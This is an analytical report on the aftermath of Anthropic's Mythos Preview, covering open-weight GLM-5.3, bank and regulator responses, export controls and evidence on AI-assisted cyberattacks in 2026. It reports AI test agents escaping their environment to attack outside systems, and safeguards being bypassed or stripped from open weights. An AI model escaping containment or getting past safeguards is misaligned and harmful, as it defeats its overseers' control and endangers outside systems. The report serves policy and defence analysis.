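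A US government order soon led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 worldwide for a time. The suspension gave GLM-5.2 an opening with Anthropic's customers, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. But once Fable 5 went on sale in June, the window also depended on its safeguards, because attackers without access to Mythos Preview could try to get past them instead of waiting, as they had to in May, for somebody else to build a similar model.

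The release probably did not end the window. An attacker who gets past Anthropic's safeguards is still using Anthropic's computers, so the company can notice, ban the account and fix the weakness. It cannot do this when an open-weight model runs on someone else's machines. Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often undo this training easily.

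Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety testing and gave selected security partners access first. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

The safeguards that came with the weights were weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, so the comparison favours their employer, but Irregular's results support their finding about GLM-5.3, which refused none of the firm's attack tasks.

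Attackers still need hardware to run GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. In the compressed format that CAISI used for GLM-5.2, with one byte per parameter, it would fill about 750 gigabytes of memory. That is far too much for an ordinary computer, but a criminal group could rent enough machines, and a state would already have them. Z.ai also sells access to GLM-5.3 on its own computers for $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written, about a twentieth of what Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview, but Z.ai could then see what the customer was doing.

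Free use helps defenders too. Axios reported that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help. Z.ai says its GLM models have found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Only 53 of these vulnerabilities were public in August. Anthropic has probably been keeping some of the same flaws private, in which case Z.ai and its partners already knew about them too.

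### Was six to twelve months too long?

Amodei overestimated how long it would take for a model close to Mythos Preview at building exploits to become free to use. The GLM-5.3 weights came out around the end of August, about ten weeks before 5 November, the earliest date his window could close. That was also less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced in April, so counting from then instead of from his speech makes little difference.

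His company had published a similar forecast on 22 May, when Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to be widely available in six to twelve months, or late November at the earliest. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that "those models have now arrived".

The estimate was reasonable when he made it. AISI's measurements for 2025 had put open-weight models six to ten months behind, close to the range he gave. Mythos Preview was also unusually far ahead. If Chinese models had stayed four to seven months behind the trend, and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of it, they would have reached its level 11 to 14 months after April, between March and June 2027. The calculation is rough because AISI and Epoch used different tests, but it shows how much faster than expected Z.ai moved.

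By a stricter standard, catching up means doing everything Mythos Preview could do, including carrying an attack through a whole network. GLM-5.3 had probably not done that by late October, when Irregular published its results, and Amodei's range could still turn out to be right by this standard. But an attacker does not need a model that can run the whole attack, since a skilled group can plan the attack itself and use the model for the exploits.

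The estimate of a six-to-twelve-month lag was also somewhat long. AISI's range of four to seven months overlaps with it only between six and seven months, and CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.3 is lower still. The lag matters beyond Mythos Preview because another window starts each time an American lab restricts a stronger model. If the lag stays at about four months, defenders will have about that long to prepare each time.

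## What did banks and governments do?

### The April meetings

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of big American banks to the Treasury to warn them about the model. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. Regulators class all five banks as systemically important, meaning their stability matters to the whole financial system. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, could not attend.

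The administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the warning was unrelated to that dispute. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News and said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model until officials had "figured everything out". His account makes the restriction sound more like a joint decision than Anthropic's announcement did.

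Central bankers elsewhere reacted within days. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks that Friday. On 14 April Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", as quoted in Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). Mythos dominated that week's International Monetary Fund (IMF) meetings in Washington, which policymakers had expected to spend on the conflict in the Middle East, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026).

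Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that an industry group convened by the Bank of England declared British finance "prepared" on 22 April. Wall Street banks were already testing Mythos on their own systems by then, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026), but British banks were not. They may well have had good emergency plans, but without testing the model they could not have known how many flaws it would find in their software.

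### Why a shared flaw is worse for the system

Banks use many of the same operating systems, cloud services and open-source components. A flaw in one of these is far more dangerous to the financial system than a flaw in one bank's own code, because it can disable many banks at once, even though it does no more harm to any single bank.

Suppose that ten banks each have a 1 per cent chance per year of a break-in that stops their payments. If the break-ins come from unrelated flaws, the chance that all ten banks suffer one in the same year is:

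0.01^10 = 10^−20

If they all come from one flaw in a program that every bank runs, and an attacker who finds it uses it against all of them, the chance is 0.01. In both cases an average of one bank is affected every ten years, so a bank looking only at its own risk would see no difference. Real banks fall somewhere between these extremes.

The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), published two days after Amodei spoke, describes a problem of correlated failures. If one bank stops paying, others can lend to it and serve its customers, but if ten stop at once, there may be nobody left to help. Companies waiting for money cannot pay their own bills, and banks short of cash may have to sell assets quickly, which lowers the value of the same assets held by other banks. The IMF thought specialised financial software had some protection because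 it is closed and therefore harder to attack than open-source code, but it expected this advantage to erode quickly.

### Dimon's year and Amodei's window

On 5 May 2026, Dimon estimated that JPMorganChase could deal with its own applications in "a year or so". A year from then is 5 May 2027, the last day of Amodei's window, and "or so" could mean later. In the event, Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights around the end of August 2026, about a third of the way through Dimon's year.

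Less than two-thirds of the danger probably remained, because a sensible bank fixes its worst flaws first and outsiders can't easily scan code they have never seen. But few banks were better placed than JPMorganChase, a launch partner in Project Glasswing, and the estimate left out software that the bank didn't write.

Dimon proposed that the big banks work together on patches for open-source programs, American Banker reported. This makes sense for a program like PaperTray. If ten banks scanned it separately, they might send the two volunteers the same bug report ten times. One good patch would protect every bank that installed it, though the volunteers would still have to review it.

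### The regulation Amodei wanted

Sorkin also asked about a possible executive order requiring new AI models to go through an approval process like the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) process for medicines. Amodei disliked the idea, saying the FDA "slows down medical progress a lot", but he didn't want a "Wild West" either. He preferred the example of the car industry, where, as Lichtenberg explained it, companies are free to innovate but must meet safety standards.

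The comparison works better for some models than for others. A car maker can recall a defective car, and Anthropic can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, which is a reason to check such models beforehand, as the FDA does with drugs.

Amodei praised Bessent's handling of the risk but called the existing arrangement "a bit of an ad hoc process" that resembled regulation but was inconsistent. He and Dimon wanted predictable rules that applied equally to every company, covered only the most serious risks and still let labs release products every month. Dimon also complained about "eight regulators asking us the same damn questions every day".

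In a spring report, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, said banks that patched promptly and used AI tools for defence would be better placed against AI-enabled attacks, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). In a joint statement on 15 May, Britain's FCA, Bank of England and Treasury said they wanted firms to fix vulnerabilities faster, more often and in greater numbers, with automation where appropriate, and to keep track of the open-source software in their networks. They added that these expectations were not new. On 21 May, New York's financial regulator urged firms to update their risk assessments and consider replacing outdated systems, according to Orrick's *NYDFS issues dual advisories on ‘frontier AI’ cybersecurity risks* (2026).

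All three asked banks to do familiar things more quickly. This was reasonable, since slow patching was an old weakness. But supervisors have no authority over the volunteers who maintain PaperTray, so their guidance could speed up only the installation of existing patches.

### Who should have the model?

On 29 May Bailey complained that British banks still could not use Mythos to check their systems, six weeks after it first caused concern. He said Anthropic was willing to share it on a trial basis, according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*.

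Four days later Anthropic announced it was adding about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 already in Project Glasswing. The new members came from more than 15 countries and from industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

The argument for widening access is that an organisation without the model has to wait for somebody else, possibly an attacker, to find its flaws. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and 200 partners were at most one in a thousand of those. The true coverage was better, because many of the new partners write software that others depend on, and their fixes protect any customer who installs them, even one without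 access to Mythos Preview. But suppliers cannot fix the programs that a hospital or bank has written for itself.

Wider access also increases the risk of misuse. Each new partner brings more employees who could abuse the model, more accounts that thieves could take over and more places where a list of unpatched flaws could leak. Anthropic required partners to meet security standards. This reduces the risk but tends to exclude small organisations with weak security, which need the most help.

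Amodei said computing power was not what prevented wider access, so the limit was for safety reasons. Anthropic gave the same reason in June, when it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Yet within ten days it judged its safeguards good enough to release Fable 5 to the public.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, objected to the way access was divided. In *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), a formal warning adopted on 25 June, the ESRB called for measures to give the EU timely access to new models. It feared that reserving them for certain institutions or countries would fragment Europe's financial market, and that the weakest institution could endanger the rest. The ESRB was arguing for the EU's interests,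 but its point about weak institutions follows from how connected banks are, since even a well-defended bank loses money if a bank that owes it a payment is offline.

### The June orders

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security on 2 June, the day Anthropic widened Glasswing. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing.

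The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Members would coordinate their searches for vulnerabilities, confirm what they found, and decide which patches to write and distribute first. This is similar to Dimon's idea of joint patching, but it extends beyond banks. The order also directed the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including the most advanced models where appropriate. Glasswing was least likely to reach these kinds of organisation.

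The order's grant provision was less well targeted. It directed officials to look for existing money that could go to people developing AI tools to detect vulnerabilities. By June, vulnerabilities were already being found much faster than they were fixed, so the money would probably have done more good paying people to review and write patches.

The order's other main part was a voluntary testing framework, which officials had 60 days to design. The head of the National Security Agency would decide which models had cyber skills advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted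 14. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It therefore didn't create the FDA for AI that Amodei wanted to avoid, but it also didn't regulate AI like cars, as he had wanted, because companies were free to ignore the framework.

Ten days later the government took a much harsher step. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the directive gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials believed they had learned of a bypass method, presumably for Fable 5's safeguards.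 Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

If officials did know of a reliable way past the safeguards, they had good reason to act fast, since anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Nationality was still a poor test of who was dangerous, because the directive covered a foreign engineer defending an American hospital but not an American criminal. Defenders who had moved to Mythos 5 lost it along with everyone else, although Anthropic said its other models, including Mythos Preview, were unaffected.

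The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Reuters later reported that Anthropic had added new safeguards.

OpenAI faced similar pressure. On 26 June it confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). That month, Axios' newsletter *AI+ Government* said American policy had become an "ad hoc system" of interventions in particular companies. Amodei had also used the words "ad hoc" in May, before Anthropic became the leading example of such interventions.

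### Europe sets a date

The ESRB published its warning on 7 July. Its general board had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The ESRB warned that if too many critical patches arrive together, a bank must either leave some flaws unpatched while it tests or cut the testing and risk causing an outage.

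On the same day, Claudia Buch, who chairs the European Central Bank's supervisory board, wrote to the heads of the euro area's most important banks. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), required each bank to submit an action plan by 31 October, with resources, responsibilities and a timetable. She wanted banks to speed up patching on a large scale, starting with systems exposed to the internet, and to have enough staff for more frequent updates. To free up their time, she postponed an annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to February 2027, which gave European banks a little of the relief from paperwork that Dimon had asked for.

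This letter was firmer than most of the guidance because it required banks to submit plans by a fixed date. But that date was late, five days before the earliest end of Amodei's window and about two months after the release of GLM-5.3, and banks would still have to carry out the plans. Buch described a long-term shift in the threat, whereas Dimon had called the danger "a temporary thing". The ESRB's view was between the two. It expected a transitional period of high risk because banks would gain the defensive benefits of AI only gradually over the next few years.

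The EU's three financial supervisory authorities (ESAs) offered a partial answer to the patching dilemma on 31 July. Their *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) suggests that banks consider automatic patching for high-risk systems, with clear rules on which patches qualify, automated tests and a way to undo a bad update. It also recommends scanning continuously for flaws and patching backup systems, because a backup with the same flaw is of little use in an emergency. Being able to undo an update makes it safer to shorten the tests, but doesn't prevent disruption before the update is reversed, such as an hour without payments.

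The ESAs stressed that these were examples, not new requirements, and that small firms did not need to do as much as large ones. They had also begun asking the technology companies that many financial firms rely on how they were dealing with the new risks, and planned to examine those companies more closely in 2027. Overseeing these suppliers is probably the most useful thing a supervisor can do about shared software, since one improvement at a large supplier reaches many banks, but much of this work will come after the window closes.

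### The framework nobody could read

The Trump administration reportedly finished its voluntary testing framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary "in name only".

The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, but the events of June support much of its case. A lab that had seen the government take Anthropic's best models offline would think hard before declining an invitation to cooperate. But the executive order denies any power to require a licence, and the export controls lasted less than three weeks. The secrecy is harder to defend. Some tests have to stay classified, but companies can't have the predictability Amodei and Dimon wanted if the rules are unpublished.

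Even a well-run framework would have done little about the deadline in Amodei's warning. He based the deadline on Chinese models, which the American government cannot test before release unless their developers agree.

### What Dimon said later

Dimon spoke about Mythos again on 15 July, at a defence and innovation summit in Pennsylvania. He called its risks a "real issue" and said the government was on top of them. He also wanted strict control over who could use such models, because "you're giving ballistic missiles to individuals with Mythos", as quoted in Reuters' *JPMorgan CEO Dimon says Anthropic’s Mythos AI risks are a ‘real issue’* (2026).

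His own bank had been using the model since April, so it would have lost nothing from tighter control. The comparison is also exaggerated, because a working exploit is only part of an attack. But he was right that access mattered, and about six weeks later anyone could download GLM-5.3.

In October, Dimon was five months into his "year or so". He told Bloomberg TV that the risk had grown tenfold, but he also tried to calm people down. He said AI had "created vulnerabilities that we didn't know about", although most of the flaws at issue were old human programming mistakes that AI had found. He refused to "get hysterical" over whether the threat was existential, The News International reported, and said the bank was "rolling up our sleeves and going to work to fix it".

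## Has the predicted wave of attacks come?

Amodei warned that failing to fix the vulnerabilities would lead to many more breaches. By early December 2026, maintainers had not patched most of the ones Anthropic had reported, and officials in Britain, the United States and Japan were describing a surge of attacks. But in the attacks that investigators have explained, the attackers mostly got in through weak passwords and other old weaknesses, and only rarely through a flaw found by AI.

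People often treat three separate claims as one: that attacks have increased, that attackers use AI more, and that more attacks exploit flaws found by AI. Attacks can increase for reasons unrelated to AI. In Verizon's 2026 report, exploited vulnerabilities were the starting point of 31 per cent of breaches, up from 20 per cent a year earlier, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and those breaches came before Mythos Preview. Attackers can also use AI without exploiting software flaws, for example to guess passwords faster. Amodei's argument was about software flaws, so the most direct test is whether attackers are using flaws that AI found. A rise in other AI-assisted attacks supports him less, though it does show that people who mean harm are getting the tools.

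### Did attackers use the extra flaws that defenders published?

Attackers exploited more vulnerabilities in 2026 than in 2025. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat intelligence group counted 141 between January and August, or about 18 a month, compared with 11 a month in 2025. But the number of vulnerabilities published each month doubled between January and August, and attackers had exploited only one in 431 of those published in 2026. Google's researchers think most of the growth in exploitation came from vulnerabilities that were already public, possibly because AI makes it easier to study patches and announcements.

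These totals don't measure Mythos Preview's effect. Mosk (2026) tried to isolate it in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* by comparing firms that had the model with firms that could not get it. The first group was Project Glasswing's twelve launch partners (including Anthropic) and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei and Lenovo, because Anthropic's terms bar Chinese-controlled companies from all its models. Most other companies were less suitable because some may have joined Glasswing when it expanded in June, and Anthropic did not name the new members.

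The method is called difference-in-differences. It asks whether the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew faster than the Chinese firms' after April, and attributes the extra growth to the model. Mosk's main equation, with its result filled in, is roughly:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + 0.784 × access

N is the number of vulnerabilities in a firm's products that became public in a month, and access is 1 if the firm had Mythos Preview and 0 if it did not. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft always publishing more than a small router maker, and the month effect accounts for changes that affected every firm. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, firms with the model disclosed roughly 120 per cent more vulnerabilities than they otherwise would have, or about 36 more per firm each month. High-impact flaws rose even more, to two and a half times the expected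 number.

The comparison is fair only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without Mythos Preview. Mosk found no clear divergence in the months before the partners got the model, and no effect when he pretended the launch had happened a year earlier. Adding Russian firms, which Anthropic also bars, did not change the result, but only nine of them had usable records. When he used 26 large firms from outside China instead, the increase was only about 40 per cent and less certain. That comparison had to stop in May, before the biggest rise in disclosures.

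Independent researchers earn rewards by finding flaws in other companies' software. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code shifted towards other companies. Compared with what researchers with no such history would suggest, they reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in the Glasswing firms' code and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They were no more likely to stop work altogether. Some of the decline may have begun before the launch. Newcomers more than made up for the decline, since total outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled.

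Publishing more flaws gives attackers more to work with, but Mosk found no evidence that they used the additional ones. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the flaws the Glasswing firms published each month within three months of publication.

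The share can fall a long way without any fall in attacks. Before the launch, the 13 firms together published about 380 flaws a month. If that number doubles and attackers still use 6.5 of them, the share changes like this:

6.5 / 380 ≈ 1.7%  
6.5 / 760 ≈ 0.9%

Mosk calls this dilution. The falling share suggests that the additional flaws were mostly ones attackers were not using, not that the firms' customers suffered fewer attacks. He describes even the fall in the share as "suggestive rather than established", because only 13 firms had the model and exploitation is rare. His counts can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

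A standard scoring system that predicts whether attackers will use a flaw rated the additional flaws as dangerous as earlier ones. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the number of flaws with public exploit code also rose about as fast as disclosures. Mosk thinks attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws that offer the best return, so a longer list of known flaws does not necessarily lead to more attacks.

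The study has several limits. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, which are among the world's largest software suppliers and have security teams that few others can match. The first evidence of attacks on Chinese products appears a median of 175 days after a flaw is published, compared with the same day for Glasswing firms. Mosk could not see whether customers had installed the patches. Most importantly for Amodei's warning, the study covers only published flaws. It therefore provides little evidence about the thousands of unpatched open-source flaws that Anthropic is keeping private, which are the ones Amodei feared attackers would find for themselves.

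### Are attacks coming sooner?

If AI helps attackers turn published flaws into exploits, the time from publication to first attack should shrink. Three measures of this delay seem to disagree, largely because they time different things.

| Source | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record published | CISA lists the flaw as exploited | Median of 2 to 5 days every year from 2022 to 2026 |
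| Mandiant | Patch released | First observed attack | Mean of 63 days in 2018–19, 5 in 2023, −7 in 2025 |
| VulnCheck | CVE record published | VulnCheck lists the flaw as exploited | Median of 120 days in 2025, 80 in early 2026 |

Lbath and colleagues, who also report the Mandiant figures, found no trend in their own measure. Mandiant's negative number means that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch came out. Both results could come from the same attacks. For example, the first attacks on five flaws might come 60 days before the patch, on the day of the patch, and 2, 5 and 18 days after it. The median would be 2 days, but the one long secret attack would lower the mean to −7. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, would also miss the early start of that attack, because it lists a flaw only once it has reliable evidence, which may come weeks after the attackers began.

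Mandiant's measure captures secret attacks better, while the CISA measure shows how quickly officials recognise attacks after publication. Neither measure is evidence that Mythos Preview sped attackers up. Most of the decline in Mandiant's measure had happened by 2023, before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software, and Mandiant's figures end before Mythos Preview existed.

VulnCheck's numbers are higher because its list includes many flaws that attackers did not exploit until months after publication, while Lbath and colleagues left out any flaw that CISA took more than 90 days to list. The drop from 120 to 80 days is evidence of some acceleration, though apparently not in the first few weeks after publication. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the number of flaws exploited within 31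 days held steady at about 200 in the first half of 2026. The share that attackers were exploiting by the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 per cent.

### Attacks on flaws that AI found

Attackers have used some vulnerabilities that AI found first. In his report on the first half of 2026, Garrity, VulnCheck's researcher, attributed 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery and confirmed attacks on 14 of them. That is 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. He had traced 126 CVE records to Project Glasswing, and attackers had used one of those vulnerabilities.

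One of the clearest cases involved BeyondTrust, whose products let technicians control computers remotely. An AI agent built by the security company Hacktron found a serious flaw in them. According to Help Net Security, Google saw one group of attackers exploit the flaw within four days of its publication and five more groups within a week. Some stole data, and others installed software that mines cryptocurrency. The discovery was defensive, but attackers used it against customers who had not yet installed the patch.

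The PHP flaws led to a more serious break-in. According to the security firm Dream, attackers scanned about 19,000 firewalls in four countries, found 240 vulnerable ones and broke into 24. Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network* reports that the attackers also reached an internal server at a US government-affiliated organisation and stole login credentials. Only about one attempt in ten succeeded, and the attackers needed a second flaw, in Linux, to take full control. CISA added the PHP flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October, according to the French technology site Clubic.

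It is debatable whether AI "found" the PHP flaws, since the PHP Foundation already knew about the underlying weakness and AI helped show that it was dangerous. Tom's Hardware noted that one could therefore argue that the flaws would have stayed harmless without AI. This is true only if no attacker would have worked out how to use them, which seems optimistic.

Dream found signs that the intruders were using AI, including Anthropic's Claude Code and hacking tools set up to run on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. The exact role of these tools is unclear, according to *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* (Tom's Guide).

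In the BeyondTrust and PHP cases, defenders had found and published the flaw before the recorded break-ins. Amodei also feared that attackers would discover flaws on their own. The best evidence that this has happened is a 24 November report by Constantin (2026), *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*. According to Amazon, hackers' AI agents discovered a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a program for labelling medical images. CISA has since added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. MONAI Label has far fewer users than PHP, so the direct damage was probably limited. But the case is close to what Amodei predicted, and it happened within his window or shortly before it opened.

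Six days after Amodei spoke in May, Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) described a similar but less certain case, in which a criminal group planned a mass attack through an unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google and the developer disclosed the flaw before the attack began. The exploit's code read like a textbook and included an invented severity score, both typical of a language model. This is good evidence that AI wrote the exploit, but it does not show that AI found the flaw.

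In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape their test environment, and then attacked several outside systems, including Hugging Face's. No hostile person was behind the attack. Lbath and colleagues cite OpenAI's own report on the incident. The incident shows that AI agents can exploit vulnerabilities in real systems as well as in benchmarks, at least when they run on a leading company's models and computers.

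### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attackers were using AI well before the autumn. Amodei had mentioned Chinese state-linked groups that tried to use Claude against American technology companies. In May, Google described Russian-linked malware padded with AI-written code to disguise its purpose, and an Android program that used Google's Gemini model to choose what to tap on a victim's screen. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told Help Net Security that similar malware was "mostly experimental".

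Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September. It said on 24 November that the attackers were using autonomous tools designed for penetration testing, in which a company pays experts to try to break into its own systems. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* names two such tools, Artex and Cairn, which anyone can download for free. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that attackers ran them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. Some of the attacks broke into systems or knocked services offline.

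The NCSC did not consider the methods new. The tools looked for systems exposed to the internet, tried weak passwords and abused poorly protected connections between programs. The centre ruled out the use of new memory flaws, the type that AI finds most easily, and even of known flaws that owners had failed to patch. But the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. The NCSC had earlier forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes, but the attackers it saw in the autumn were succeeding with even simpler methods.

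British figures for the year to 31 August 2026 show no wave. The NCSC helped with 337 incidents that year, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, down from 429 the year before, according to TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025). The number it classed as nationally significant apparently fell from nearly half of the 429 to 80. But The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) implies about 200 a year, so the NCSC may have changed how it counts. The year also ended just as the reported rise began. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, has since warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

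Japan has published the most dramatic numbers. Its privacy regulator received 303 reports of data breaches in September, or about 10 a day, and 830 in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April*. Companies have to report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, so the surge is unlikely to be just a backlog of delayed reports, although some of the break-ins may have happened earlier.

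The number of separate attacks probably rose by less than the fivefold increase in the regulator's daily reports. *Double Trouble*, an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com, points out that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its customers, each of whom may file a report. A private research institute counted 193 incidents in October, up 138 per cent from September.

Many people in Japan blame AI for the attacks, but nobody has shown how many of them involved it. A comparison with the United States suggests that something local also played a part. According to TRT Haber's summary of a *Financial Times* report, Japan had about half as many reported incidents per person as the United States from January to September, but 43 per cent more in October. Attackers could have used the same AI tools against either country, so the tools alone do not explain why Japan's rate overtook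 the American one. Attackers may have concentrated on Japan, or on suppliers that many Japanese companies share.

The FBI said in an advisory on Artex that hackers using it for AI-driven attacks could go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. According to Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı*, one campaign in October tried to log in to more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft 365 environments after an attack on the software supplier ConnectWise. This again involved login details and a shared supplier, and the article does not mention any flaw found by AI.

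On 5 December the FBI issued a broader public warning that attackers had been using AI tools with limited human involvement against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* links the warning to recent break-ins at an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and the Agriculture Department. It cites a New York Times report that American officials increasingly suspect hackers affiliated with China who used Artex. The agencies have not confirmed this publicly, and China denies it.

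These reports leave little doubt that attackers are using AI more. They also fit Amodei's timetable, since the rise began shortly before the earliest end of his window. But they only weakly support his explanation, because if most of the attackers are guessing passwords, patching every flaw that Mythos Preview found would not have kept them out.

### Schools, hospitals and banks

Amodei named schools, hospitals and banks as likely victims, probably of ransomware. So far there is more evidence of harm to financial firms than to schools or hospitals. The FBI's Artex advisory cited an attack on a South Korean financial institution that exposed the personal details of about 67,000 people. In Japan, Rakuten Securities lost about 4.4 million records. At another Japanese brokerage, IwaiCosmo, attackers placed unauthorised orders in seven customers' accounts. They did so through a contractor's computers,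 and investigators believe they used AI, according to The Straits Times' *Data breach threatens to expose 125,000 staff records across Japan’s police forces*. IwaiCosmo reversed the effects of the orders.

These cases involved data theft and, at IwaiCosmo, unauthorised trading, not ransomware. The official counts also make it hard to track the victims Amodei had in mind. Japan's 830 reports exclude financial firms. The FBI listed healthcare and finance among the sectors that Artex users had attacked since August, but Habertürk's account gives no number for either and does not mention schools. Ransomware attacks on hospitals could be rising without appearing in any of these figures, so this part of the prediction is neither confirmed nor refuted.

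### Why have attackers used so few of the flaws?

Good defence partly explains the lack of recorded mass attacks. Researchers and technology companies spent two months preparing protections against the PHP flaws before the patch came out, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. Mosk found that the Glasswing firms fixed flaws reported by outsiders as quickly as before, despite having many more to deal with. But defence cannot explain the lack of recorded mass attacks on open-source software, where maintainers have yet to patch thousands of the flaws that Anthropic reported.

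Attackers also seem to have had easier options. In June, Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*) that many AI-made exploits in real attacks were not very good yet, and that attackers' skill at using AI on a large scale "has not caught up with the desire to do so". The autumn attacks suggest that attackers have since become better at using AI, but mainly to speed up simple methods. An attacker who can get in by guessing a password does not need to spend $2,000 on an exploit, which is the average cost of the Windows exploits that Mythos Preview built. This explanation fits the evidence best, at least up to the summer. If it is right, attackers may turn to software flaws once their targets fix the passwords.

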